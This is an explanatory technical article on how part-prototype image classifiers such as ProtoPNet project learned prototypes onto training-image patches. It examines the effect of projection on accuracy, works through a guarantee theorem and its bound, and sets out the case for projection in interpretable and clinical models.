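# Prototype projection in interpretable neural networks: accuracy, interpretability and the case for each choice

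## How prototype-based classifiers reach and explain a decision

A part-prototype network is a neural network that classifies an image by scoring how closely parts of the image resemble learned prototypes. Given a photograph of a sparrow, it can match the head with a prototypical head and the wing with a prototypical wing, and show how much each resemblance added to the final answer. An ordinary deep network provides no comparable explanation, because it converts pixels into a label through millions of multiplications that people can't interpret as reasons.

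One way to explain a neural network's decisions is to train the network as usual and fit an explanation to it afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that this requires a separate modelling effort and can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, none of them correct. They wanted the explanation to come from the model's own computation. Such an explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used to reach its decision.

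Comparing an image with prototypes explains a decision only if a person can see what the prototypes represent. Training produces each prototype as a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any actual image. Projection, a common remedy, replaces those numbers with the numbers for the nearest piece of a training image, which can change the model's predictions.

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) is the most popular interpretable deep learning architecture, according to *Birds look like cars* (2025). Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2018, final version 2019), with bird photographs as their main example. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes the general form of a ProtoPNet as a backbone, a prototype layer, and a last layer that combines the prototype scores into class scores.

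### From photograph to class score

The backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took theirs from VGG-16, a standard image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept its 13 convolutional layers and added two small ones. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels goes in, pooling steps halve its width and height five times, and a grid of 7 by 7 cells comes out. Each cell holds a vector of 512 numbers, a latent patch, which stands for one region of the photograph. (The region has no sharp edge. Each cell sits over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the stacked layers feed it information from a much wider area.)

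The prototype layer stores 2,000 prototype vectors, ten for each of 200 bird species. Each is also 512 numbers long, so the network can measure the distance between any prototype and any latent patch directly. One photograph yields 49 distances per prototype, or 98,000 in all. For each prototype the network keeps only the closest patch and converts its distance d into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

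Here ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. (The 2018 text has log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), which differs only by an ε in the numerator.) With ε at 0.0001, for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

A high score means that some patch of the photograph lies very close to the prototype, and a score near zero means that no patch does. Only the best match counts, so a head in the upper right corner can score as well as one in the middle. The score falls most steeply when the distance is near zero. A squared distance of 0.01 halves the maximum score, while an increase from 1 to 10 lowers the score by only about 0.6.

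Chen and colleagues illustrate the design with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. A prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 1.993 on its best-matching patch, and one for the head of a field sparrow scores 0.697. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.16 and 0.99. The network can also enlarge a prototype's 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heat map to show which region produced the match.

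For each species, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores. This sum is the species' logit, its score before conversion into a probability. During the main part of training, the weights are fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The clay-coloured sparrow's logit is therefore the sum of its own ten similarity scores minus half the sum of the other 1,990. Late in training, Chen and colleagues adjust the weights and shrink the negative ones towards zero so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

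For example, in a larger version of the network, with twelve prototypes per species and cropped photographs of 336 by 336 pixels, a test image of a Lincoln's sparrow scored 3.758 against a wing-and-body prototype of that species and 2.282 against a head prototype. After weighting, these matches added 3.938 and 3.101 points to the species' total. The final totals were 22.749 for Lincoln's sparrow and 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow. The network predicts the species with the highest total, and this gap means it assigns Lincoln's sparrow about 2,600 times the probability of Henslow's.

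The same tally is available when the answer is wrong. When the network labelled a downy woodpecker as a red-cockaded woodpecker, Chen and colleagues could trace the error to the wing, which had scored higher against a red-cockaded prototype than against a downy one. According to *This Looks Better than That* (2024), the main attraction of the design is that a person can audit each part of the reasoning as a visible comparison, followed by a multiplication and a sum. This is true of everything after the backbone, since the last layer receives only the similarity scores, but why the backbone places two patches close together is as hard to read as in any other deep network.

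### What training rewards

Chen and colleagues train the backbone and the prototypes together, in many small steps that each lower a loss on a batch of training images. The loss has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for misclassification. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct species, averaged over all n training images. This term trains the model to be accurate, and classifiers without prototypes use it too.

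The cluster cost, Clst, draws patches and prototypes of the same species together:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖²

The minimum is taken over all patches z of image i and all prototypes pⱼ of the image's species. A training photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, has 49 patches, and its species has ten prototypes. The photograph adds to the loss only the squared distance between the closest patch and prototype. The other patches, which may show sky or a branch, add nothing.

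The separation cost, Sep, has the same form with the opposite sign:

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖²

This time the minimum is taken over the 1,990 prototypes of all the other species. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the distance grows, so training moves the patches of a clay-coloured sparrow away from the nearest prototype of another species, such as the field sparrow or house wren. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Chen and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1, so the pull has ten times the weight of the push.

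Like the separation cost, the fixed weights in the last layer push prototypes away from patches of other classes. If a patch from a field sparrow photograph lies near a clay-coloured sparrow prototype, the weight of −0.5 lowers the field sparrow's logit, which raises the cross-entropy. A prototype for something that many species share, such as plain brown feathers, therefore raises the loss more than a prototype for a marking found in only one species.

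### Why a learned prototype is opaque

This loss does not require a prototype to equal a patch of any image. A prototype starts as random numbers, and training moves it in whatever direction lowers the loss. The cluster cost pulls it towards patches from many photographs at once. The point with the smallest average squared distance to those patches is their mean, which usually does not match any of them. Cross-entropy and the separation cost then move the prototype away from that mean.

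The cluster cost averages over images and counts only the nearest prototype for each. A prototype that is never the nearest contributes nothing to the cost, so this term does not prevent it from staying far from every training patch.

An unprojected prototype, one left where training put it, therefore gives only part of an explanation. The heat map shows which region of the new photograph matched, but the prototype it matched is a list of 512 unlabeled numbers. The prototype may respond to a striped crown, a shade of brown or out-of-focus leaves, and a person cannot tell which from the numbers. The sum that produces the logit is still exact, but a person cannot identify the visual feature behind each term.

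### Drawing the prototype with a decoder

Before ProtoPNet, Li and colleagues solved this problem with an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. For handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixel values to 40 numbers. The model's 15 prototypes were also vectors of 40 numbers, so the decoder could turn any of them into a picture.

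A decoder will produce some picture from any vector, though, and the picture need not look like anything. Li and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss, alongside the usual ones for misclassification and for poor reconstruction:

- R₁ is the average, over prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest encoded training image.
- R₂ is the average, over training images, of the squared distance from the encoded image to the nearest prototype.

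R₁ keeps each prototype near the code of a real image. A continuous decoder turns two very close vectors into similar pictures, so such a prototype should decode into something realistic. R₂ spreads the prototypes out so that every training image has one nearby. Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer-rendered cars seen from eleven angles. When they removed R₁, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. Removing R₂ left some prototypes nearly alike, and together they no longer represented the whole dataset. ProtoPNet's cluster cost resembles R₂ but applies to image parts and only to prototypes of the right class. ProtoPNet's loss has no counterpart to R₁.

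On these simple images, the design barely reduced accuracy. The digit model reached 99.22% on test images, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. On the rendered cars the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

Chen and colleagues report that a decoder trained on bird photographs failed to produce realistic prototype images. They say this in one sentence, without measurements or examples, but it fits what Li and colleagues had already seen on easier images. Their decoded cars all had the same average colour, and their decoded clothes, from a benchmark of fashion items, lost stripes and collars. Losing such detail did little harm when the task was to tell a shirt from a shoe, but stripes are often the only difference between sparrow species.

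A second mismatch was that a prototype in the earlier model has the shape of an entire encoded image, so its picture is a whole digit or a whole car, whereas ProtoPNet compares parts of images. Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder, found the network easier to train without it, and used pieces of training photographs as the pictures. Some later models have brought decoders back.

### Two datasets of near-identical things

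Much of the evidence on part-prototype networks comes from two collections of photographs in which the classes differ only in small details. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes one of them, usually called CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some of the species apart, including many of the sparrows, while birds of the same species can look very different depending on lighting, background and pose. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. ProtoPNet learns only from the species labels, so researchers can use the part positions to check where its prototypes fall on the bird.

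TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, which leaves only about 30 training images per species. Chen and colleagues increased this to about 1,200 per species by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring the originals.

The finished ProtoPNet classified 71.4% of full test photographs correctly and 74.5% of photographs cropped to the bird. Other researchers reported 70.4% and 76.4%, respectively, for a plain VGG-16. These figures compare two complete designs after all training, so they can't show how projection alone affects accuracy.

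The dataset's web page at Caltech warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on some of the test images, which could inflate the absolute accuracy. The overlap matters less for a before-and-after comparison of one trained model, since both measurements use the same backbone.

The second collection, Stanford Cars, contains 16,185 photographs. Krause, Stark and colleagues, in *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, started from a car website's list of every type made since 1990, merged the types that looked the same, and collected pictures of the resulting classes from Flickr, Google and Bing. They counted 197 car models, but the released version has 196. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 8,144 training and 8,041 test images. Classes are typically as narrow as "2012 BMW M3 coupe". Cars are rigid,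 so a grille or headlamp changes mainly with the camera's viewpoint, whereas a bird's wing can be folded, spread or half hidden behind a branch. Cars were also easier for older methods to classify. Krause, Deng and colleagues, in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, reached 69.5% accuracy on cropped photographs without a deep network. Wah and colleagues' best baseline for uncropped bird photographs reached 10.3%, though cropping explains some of the difference.

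## The projection step and how it can change a prediction

Projection replaces a learned prototype vector with a latent patch from a training image, so a person can look up the image the patch came from. The network then compares new images with this patch instead of the vector it learned, which changes its similarity scores and sometimes its prediction.

### The update rule

For a prototype pⱼ that belongs to class k, Chen and colleagues define the update as

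pⱼ ← argmin ‖z − pⱼ‖², over all z in Zⱼ

Here Zⱼ is the set of all latent patches from all training images of class k, and argmin means "the z that makes the expression smallest". To project a clay-coloured sparrow prototype, we run the species' training photographs through the backbone, measure the distance from the prototype to every patch, and replace the prototype with the closest patch. About 30 photographs with 49 patches each give roughly 1,470 candidates, before counting the rotated and mirrored copies. The projection distance is the distance from the old vector to the new one.

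The search covers only the prototype's own class because each prototype is meant to show a typical part of one species. This restriction can make the prototype move farther. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a cardinal lies close to a prototype for the body of a summer tanager, since both birds are red. If a cardinal patch were the closest to a tanager prototype, the update would still have to move the prototype to a tanager patch farther away.

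Projection can also move two prototypes to the same training patch. When the network classified a photograph of a common tern, its second and third strongest matches were the same piece of the same training image, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues see no problem in this, because one can treat the pair as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. That is fair for reading the explanation, but before projection the two vectors could respond differently to a new photograph. Projection makes them identical, so the network ends up with fewer distinct prototypes.

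### When projection happens

The 2018 text of *This Looks Like That* describes three training stages, each run once: train everything below the last layer, project the prototypes, then adjust the last layer. The first stage took 11 epochs, or passes through the training images. For the first five, Chen and colleagues trained only the prototypes and the two small layers they had added to the backbone. They then trained the whole backbone as well for five more, and finished with one epoch at a tenth of the learning rate.

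*ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to detect epilepsy-related discharges in recordings of brain activity. It reports that the original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes repeatedly, at epochs 10, 20 and 30, and let them move freely in between. Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin worked on both papers, so they were in a position to know. This schedule doesn't fit the 11 epochs given in the 2018 text, and it probably changed before the final version.

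*Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* sets out the cycle that ProtoPNet and several of its successors follow:

1. Train the prototypes and the added layers.
2. Train everything except the last layer.
3. Project the prototypes.
4. Retrain the last layer alone, repeat steps 2 and 3, and continue in this way until the model stops improving.
5. Retrain the last layer one final time.

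Some of the experiments in the appendix allowed up to 32 rounds of this after the first projection.

The order matters because any further training in step 2 undoes the projection. Training moves the prototypes away from their patches. It also changes the backbone, which then produces different vectors for the same patches, so the prototypes would no longer match even if they stayed fixed. The prototypes in a finished model therefore match their patches exactly only if nothing except the last layer changed after the final projection. The earlier projections restart training from the vectors of real patches, which gives the backbone a chance to adapt to them.

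ProtoTree, a related model that uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree, projects only once, at the end of training. The experiments in the appendix centred on about 30 epochs of warm-up and 70 of joint training for ProtoTree. No training follows the projection, so no later step can correct a prediction that it changes.

### The last-layer refit

ProtoPNet does have a correction. After projection, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes and retrain only the weights that turn similarity scores into logits. Tang and colleagues likewise always refit the last layer directly after projecting. In a network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species there are 400,000 of these weights, and the refit minimises

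cross-entropy + λ Σ |w|

The sum runs over the 398,000 weights that connect a prototype to a species other than its own. The penalty shrinks these weights from their starting value of −0.5 towards zero. It does not apply to the 2,000 weights between prototypes and their own species, so those can grow if that helps classify the training images. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.0001.

During the refit, only the last layer's weights are trained, so each photograph is a fixed list of 2,000 similarity scores and each logit is a weighted sum of them. That makes the problem convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. Chen and colleagues say that the refit improves accuracy after projection, but the 2018 text gives only the accuracy of the finished network, not how much accuracy was lost in projection or how much the refit recovered.

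The worked examples show which way the weights moved. In the Lincoln's sparrow example, dividing the points each of the two prototypes contributed by its similarity score gives weights of about 1.05 and 1.36, both up from a starting value of 1. Larger weights can make up for scores that projection lowered, though some of the growth may have come from removing the negative weights, which happens in the same step.

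### Why a restriction to real patches can raise the loss

Free and projected prototypes differ in the same way as the centres in k-means and k-medoids, two standard clustering methods. Both methods look for k centres as close as possible to a set of data points. A k-means centre can be anywhere, while a k-medoids centre must be one of the data points.

If a single centre for the points 0, 1 and 5 can be placed anywhere, the best position is the mean, 2, and the squared distances to it add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The best centre among the data points is 1, which gives 1 + 0 + 16 = 17. For any data set, the best unrestricted centre is at least as good as the best data point, because an unrestricted centre can also be placed at a data point.

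For the same reason, requiring prototypes to equal training patches cannot lower the best training loss that a part-prototype network can reach. For squared distances, moving a centre away from the mean of its points raises the average squared distance by exactly the square of the distance moved. In the example, the centre moved by 1, so the average rose by 1 and the total over three points rose by 3. Moving a prototype away from the mean of its patches would raise the cluster cost in the same way, as long as each photograph kept the same closest patch and prototype.

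Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest training patch, regardless of how this affects the predictions. A patch slightly farther away might give a lower cross-entropy, the classification loss, on the training images. The loss after projection can therefore be higher than it has to be when prototypes are restricted to training patches.

It is harder to say how much this affects a real network. The inequality concerns the best attainable loss, and training by gradient descent usually stops short of it. The backbone can also learn to place patches very close to the prototypes, in which case the restriction barely increases the loss.

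The effect of projection on test accuracy remains uncertain. Before projection, a prototype may have fitted accidental details of 30 training photographs, and moving it could then make the network more accurate on new ones. Training accuracy is a poor guide to this effect because projection gives each prototype a perfect match in the photograph that supplied its patch. With ε at 0.0001, that photograph scores 9.21 against the prototype, a score that a new photograph has almost no chance of reaching.

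### A prediction that flips

Suppose that each latent patch is a single number instead of a vector of 512 numbers. There are two species with one prototype each. Every last-layer weight is 1 for the prototype's own species and 0 for the other, and ε is 0.0001. A test photograph has its patch at 0. The correct species' prototype is at 0.2, and its nearest training patch from the same species is at 0.5. The other species' prototype is at −0.4, the same position as a training patch, so projection doesn't move it.

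| Prototype | Position | Squared distance to the test patch | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct species, before projection | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Correct species, after projection | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Rival species, before and after | −0.4 | 0.16 | 1.98 |

Before projection, the correct species scores 3.26 and an incorrect one scores 1.98. Projection lowers the correct species' score to 1.61 and leaves the other at 1.98, so the network now predicts the wrong species, although neither the photograph nor the backbone has changed.

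With equal weights, the network assigns a patch to the species with the nearer prototype, so the boundary between the species lies halfway between the prototypes. Projection moves this boundary from −0.1 to 0.05, which changes the label of every patch in between. Some of these changes may correct errors. For example, if a photograph of the rival species has its patch at −0.05, the network misclassifies it before projection, by 2.83 to 2.21, but classifies it correctly afterwards because the other species' score drops to 1.46. Accuracy rises if more of the test photographs between −0.1 and 0.05 show the rival species, and falls if more show the other species.

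The refit can restore the original photograph's label. If the weight of the projected prototype rises from 1 to 1.25, its score of 1.61 contributes 2.01 points, slightly more than the rival's 1.98. But the new boundary lies at about −0.004, so most of the strip keeps its changed label. A weight of about 1.88 would bring the boundary back to −0.1 but cause a new error elsewhere. A patch at −3 would now go to the species with the prototype at 0.5, even though the rival's prototype is much closer. Changing the weight multiplies the score everywhere by the same factor, so it can't move the peak of the score back to 0.2.

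The drop in score also depends on how closely the photograph matched the prototype before projection. Here the distance grew from 0.2 to 0.5 and the score fell by 1.65. Had the distance grown from 2 to 2.3, the score would have fallen by only 0.05, because the formula is steep near zero and almost flat farther out. Projection can therefore have the largest effect on close matches, which also contribute most to an explanation.

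The example puts the prototype on a line, where it can move only towards the test patch or away from it, and moves it away. In 512 dimensions it can also move sideways. Moving it 0.3 at right angles to the line between patch and prototype would raise the squared distance from 0.04 to 0.13 and lower the score to 2.16, still above the rival's 1.98. A real logit also adds up ten such scores per species, so a gain on one prototype may offset a loss on another.

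### A guarantee for confident predictions

Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the network was confident enough beforehand. This is Theorem 2.1 in the final version of their paper. It concerns one image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, write b for its position before projection, a for its position after, z for the patch of the image closest to b, and d for the distance between z and b. The theorem has four assumptions:

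- **Same patch.** The patch z is still the closest one to the prototype after projection.
- **Small moves.** A single number δ between 0 and 1 satisfies two sets of conditions. For prototypes of the correct class, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)·d, and d ≤ √(1−δ). For all other prototypes, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ·d − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- **Equal numbers.** Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
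- **Simple weights.** The last-layer weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between a prototype and any other class.

Under these assumptions the logit of the correct class falls by at most

Δmax = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and no other logit rises by more than Δmax. If the top two logits were at least 2Δmax apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

The conditions on movement are strict. Since d must be below 1 for every prototype of the correct class, all ten need a similarity score above 0.69 on the photograph. A branch in front of the bird's head could be enough to make the photograph fail this condition. For any δ, no prototype of the correct class may move by more than about 0.17, and no other prototype may move by more than about a fifth of its distance from the image. In the example on the line, d is 0.2, so δ can be at most 0.96 and the prototype may move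 by at most 0.08, but it moved by 0.3.

Even when the moves are small enough, the theorem requires a very large gap between the logits. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) equals 2 + δ(1−δ), which is above 2 for every permitted δ and reaches 2.25 at δ = 0.5. With ten prototypes per class, Δmax is therefore always above 10 log 2, or 6.93, and the guarantee requires a gap of at least 13.9. A network with that gap gives the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The requirement doesn't shrink with the projection distance. Even if no prototype moved, so that no prediction could change, the theorem would still require a gap of 13.9.

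In Chen and colleagues' example of a correct classification, the logit for Lincoln's sparrow exceeded the logit for Henslow's sparrow by 7.86. That network had twelve prototypes per class, so the theorem would have required a gap of at least 16.6. The comparison is rough because the published logits come from the finished network with its refitted weights, but it suggests that many ordinary correct predictions fall outside the guarantee. The common tern certainly would, since its logit was very close to the black tern's.

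### Where the factor of two comes from

The full proof is in supplement S1 of the paper, but the bound can be rebuilt from the assumptions. Let d′ be the distance between the image patch and the prototype after projection. The similarity score then changes by

log((d′² + 1)/(d² + 1)) + log((d² + ε)/(d′² + ε))

The score of a correct-class prototype should not fall too far. The assumption on movement keeps d′ below √(1+δ)·d, so the second term can't be lower than −log(1+δ). For the first term, setting d′ to zero, the smallest possible distance, and using the assumption that d² is at most 1 − δ gives a lower limit of −log(2−δ). Adding the two limits and multiplying by the number of prototypes produces Δmax exactly. The assumption d ≤ √(1−δ) has no other obvious use, so this is very probably the step that keeps the bound from shrinking.

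This step is also avoidable. The first limit is based on the patch ending up at distance zero from the prototype, and the second on it ending up as far away as the assumptions allow, but the same patch can't do both. If d′ is larger than d, the first term is positive and reduces the drop in the score. If d′ is smaller than d, the score doesn't drop at all. So the score can't drop by more than log(1+δ).

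The bound for the other classes counts two incompatible cases in the same manner. Their scores rise only if the patch ends up closer to the prototype, and the assumption on movement limits each rise to −2 log(1−θ). A gap larger than m′(log(1+δ) − 2 log(1−θ)) is therefore enough. For ten prototypes per class, the two requirements compare as follows:

| δ | Largest move for the correct class, as a share of d | Gap required by Theorem 2.1 | Gap sufficient under the tighter bound |
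|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 16.2 | 8.1 |

Under the tighter bound, a small gap is enough to guarantee the same prediction when the prototypes move only a little. The bound also doesn't need the assumption that the same patch remains closest, because the distance from a prototype to its nearest patch can't change by more than the prototype moves. The figure of 13.9 comes from how the looser bound adds up its worst cases, and isn't evidence that small projections are dangerous. The tighter bound is still of little use for a network whose prototypes move far compared with their distance from the test patches.

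### What the theorem leaves out

The assumed weights of 1 and 0 differ from the initial training weights of 1 and −0.5, but the difference is harmless at the first projection. With weights of 1 and −0.5, each species' logit equals 1.5 times the sum of its own similarity scores minus half the sum of all 2,000 scores. The second term is the same for every species, so the ranking depends only on the first, as it does with weights of 1 and 0. The gaps between logits are 1.5 times as large, and the gap required for the guarantee increases by the same factor, to 20.8.

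After the first refit, this shortcut no longer works. Weights such as 1.05 and 1.36 magnify some changes in similarity more than others, and a prototype may keep a small negative weight for one species and none for another. When training repeats the cycle, later projections start from refitted weights, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the last projection, which fixes the prototypes of the finished model. One could extend the theorem by multiplying each change in score by its weight, but the required gap would then depend on the network's weights.

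The theorem also applies only to images that the network classified correctly before projection. Projection may correct a misclassified image's label, leave it unchanged or change it to another wrong class. The theorem's assumptions can't be checked for an image that the network hasn't seen, because they depend on the distances between that image's patches and the prototypes.

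## The case for projecting prototypes onto training images

The main defenders of projection are Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University, where ProtoPNet originated, and researchers elsewhere who build on the group's models. They accept that projection can change some predictions because they want every picture in an explanation to represent something the network used in its calculation.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

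Rudin argued more broadly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that decisions about medical treatment or prison sentences should use models people can read directly. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box, a model whose reasoning people can't follow, can't match it on every input, because an explanation that did would be an equivalent model and would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which.

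Rudin rejected the common objection that interpretable models must be less accurate, calling it a myth. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is interpretable. An interpretable model also makes it easier to find mistakes in the data, and fixing those can raise accuracy.

ProtoPNet's results partly support her. In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks trained on the same cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate with two VGG backbones, but 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with four other backbones. *This Looks Better than That* reports that several later models match or beat ordinary networks. But these comparisons are again between complete models, so they don't isolate the effect of projection.

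### The identity argument

Rudin's position favours models that explain themselves, but it doesn't yet say why a prototype should equal a training patch. The argument for that has four steps:

1. A faithful explanation shows what the model used to reach its decision.
2. A part-prototype network uses its prototype vectors to compute every logit.
3. After projection, each prototype vector is the latent patch of a known training image.
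4. A picture of that part of the training image therefore shows the source of a vector that the network used.

Chen and colleagues stress that the prototype is identical to the latent patch. They contrast this with an ordinary network, where someone can find the images that most strongly activate a filter and call them its prototypes. The network never compares a new photograph with those images, so explanations built on them may not be faithful. The same objection applies to illustrating an unprojected prototype with the nearest training patch.

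In the earlier example on a line, projection moved the correct species' prototype from 0.2 to a training patch at 0.5, farther from the test photograph at 0. Without projection, an explanation would show that patch next to a score of 3.26, although the network's formula gives the patch only 1.61. The picture for the winning species would also be farther from the photograph (0.5) than the picture for the losing species (0.4). After projection, the score shown is the pictured patch's actual score. The network now predicts the wrong species, but a reader can see which comparison led to the error.

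Projection does not change the picture shown for a prototype, because it selects the same patch that someone would choose as an illustration. It only ensures that the score is computed from that patch. How much this matters depends on how far projection moves the prototype. If a prototype is already very close to its nearest patch, the scores with and without projection will usually be almost equal, and the unprojected explanation is only slightly inaccurate.

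Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) also require prototypes to be projected onto recordings with the right label in *ProtoSSL*, their method for building prototype models of heart recordings. They tried projecting prototypes onto the most similar recording regardless of its diagnosis, but judged the resulting explanations invalid because the recording might not show the condition it was supposed to illustrate. They also rejected unprojected prototypes because these never correspond to a real case. They based both judgements on their definition of a case-based explanation, not on a test with readers.

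After projection, a prototype's vector is identical to that of a training patch, but the picture shown for it is less exact. To draw the picture, Chen and colleagues compute the prototype's heat map on the source photograph and show the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest values. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle covers at least the area of a 50-by-50 square. The designers chose the threshold, and it does not affect classification.

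For photographs, the displayed rectangle also leaves out some of the wider area that feeds into a latent patch, so it only approximates the area behind the vector. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting each ten-second heart recording into 19 overlapping one-second windows and running each through the backbone separately. The highlighted second then contains everything the network used to compute that similarity score.

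### Inspecting and removing a prototype

People can look up the source of a projected prototype. An ornithologist can open the original photograph, check its species label, and see whether the prototype lies on the bird or on the branch beneath it. In medicine, the source is a patient's recording or scan, which a specialist can read again.

Chen and colleagues also examined the patches closest to a prototype. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest training patches came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and the software could remove that prototype automatically. This check uses a prototype's neighbours, so it would work for unprojected prototypes too.

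An expert can also remove a prototype by hand. Since a logit is a sum, the expert can calculate in advance how much the removal will change each species' total. In the Lincoln's sparrow example, one head prototype contributed 3.101 of the species' 22.749 points. Without it the total would be 19.648, still well above the 14.891 points for Henslow's sparrow. Henslow's total could rise a little if the prototype had a negative weight for that species. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a tool for finding new last-layer weights that work without the rejected prototype.

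Projection helps a doctor decide whether to remove a prototype, because a doctor can recognise a mislabelled recording but can't judge a list of numbers. The subtraction itself works equally well for an unprojected prototype.

Tang and colleagues also favour projection because it keeps prototypes in parts of the latent space where training data exist. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, and a prototype far from every patch may not represent anything found in real images. Projection moves such a prototype onto a real patch, but the long move also changes the network most. The new patch shows what the prototype now represents, but reveals little about what it responded to before. The nearest patch can also be unusual, for example because it comes from a blurred or mislabelled photograph.

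### Looser forms of projection

Later models from the same circle of researchers relax the rule that a prototype must equal one patch. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, build each prototype from four or nine parts that can shift relative to one another, so it can match a bird whether its wings are folded or spread. For each photograph, the network predicts how far each part should shift.

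Donnelly and colleagues project all the parts of a prototype onto the same training image, so a person can see them in place on one bird. If they projected the parts onto different images, a prototype might combine the beak of one bird with the tail of another.

The parts may land between grid cells, though, in which case the network computes a vector from up to four neighbouring latent patches. All vectors in this model must have the same length because it measures similarity by angle, but ordinary averaging would shorten them. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the entries and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and a length of 1. A projected part can therefore be a blend that equals no single latent patch, although it still comes from a known place in a known photograph.

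On full bird photographs, the version with four parts per prototype was more accurate than an ordinary network with all seven backbones tested, by 0.4 to 7.7 points. Shifting the parts contributed little, since the same design with fixed parts did about as well. Donnelly and colleagues also observed that the network sometimes treats two image parts as similar when they show different things. Projection can't prevent this, because the backbone determines which image parts count as similar to the prototype that projection fixes.

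ProtoConcepts, which Ma, Zhao, Chen and Rudin introduced in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), departs further from the original rule. According to *This Looks Better than That*, it skips projection and treats each prototype as a ball in the latent space. Any patch inside the ball represents the prototype equally well, so the explanation can show many patches instead of one. This helps with an ambiguity that projection leaves. A reader can't tell from a single picture of a red wing whether the prototype represents the colour or the wing, but a set that also includes red heads and red tails suggests the colour. The drawback is that no displayed patch is identical to the vector at the centre of the ball, so the link between picture and calculation depends on the rule that all patches inside the ball count equally.

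ProtoViT (2024) adapts projection to vision transformers. These networks divide a photograph into square patches, compute a vector for each, and repeatedly mix information between the vectors. ProtoViT builds a prototype from several vectors and projects them onto patches from training images. Each projected vector still equals the vector of a training patch, but because of the mixing, that vector can also contain information from distant parts of the photograph.

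### ProtoEEGNet

The practical case for traceable prototypes is clearest in clinical models. Tang and colleagues trained ProtoEEGNet on 16,646 one-second recordings of brain activity from patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Eight specialists had each judged whether a recording contained an epilepsy-related discharge, and they often disagreed. Tang and colleagues treated each possible number of "yes" votes, from zero to eight, as a separate class with 12 prototypes.

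Each prototype represents a whole one-second recording, so there is no rectangle to choose. After projection, each prototype is a recording that eight specialists voted on. A doctor can see that a new recording resembles one on which the specialists split four to four, and look at the older recording to understand why they disagreed.

Tang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive recording above a random negative one. ProtoEEGNet reached 0.861, against 0.855 for SpikeNet, a black-box network. Without the recordings that had three to five votes, ProtoEEGNet reached 0.928 and SpikeNet 0.914. Both leads are small, and ProtoEEGNet uses a modified, retrained SpikeNet as its backbone, so the comparison can't show that prototypes caused the improvement. It suggests that a projected model can perform about as well as a strong black-box model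 on a medical task.

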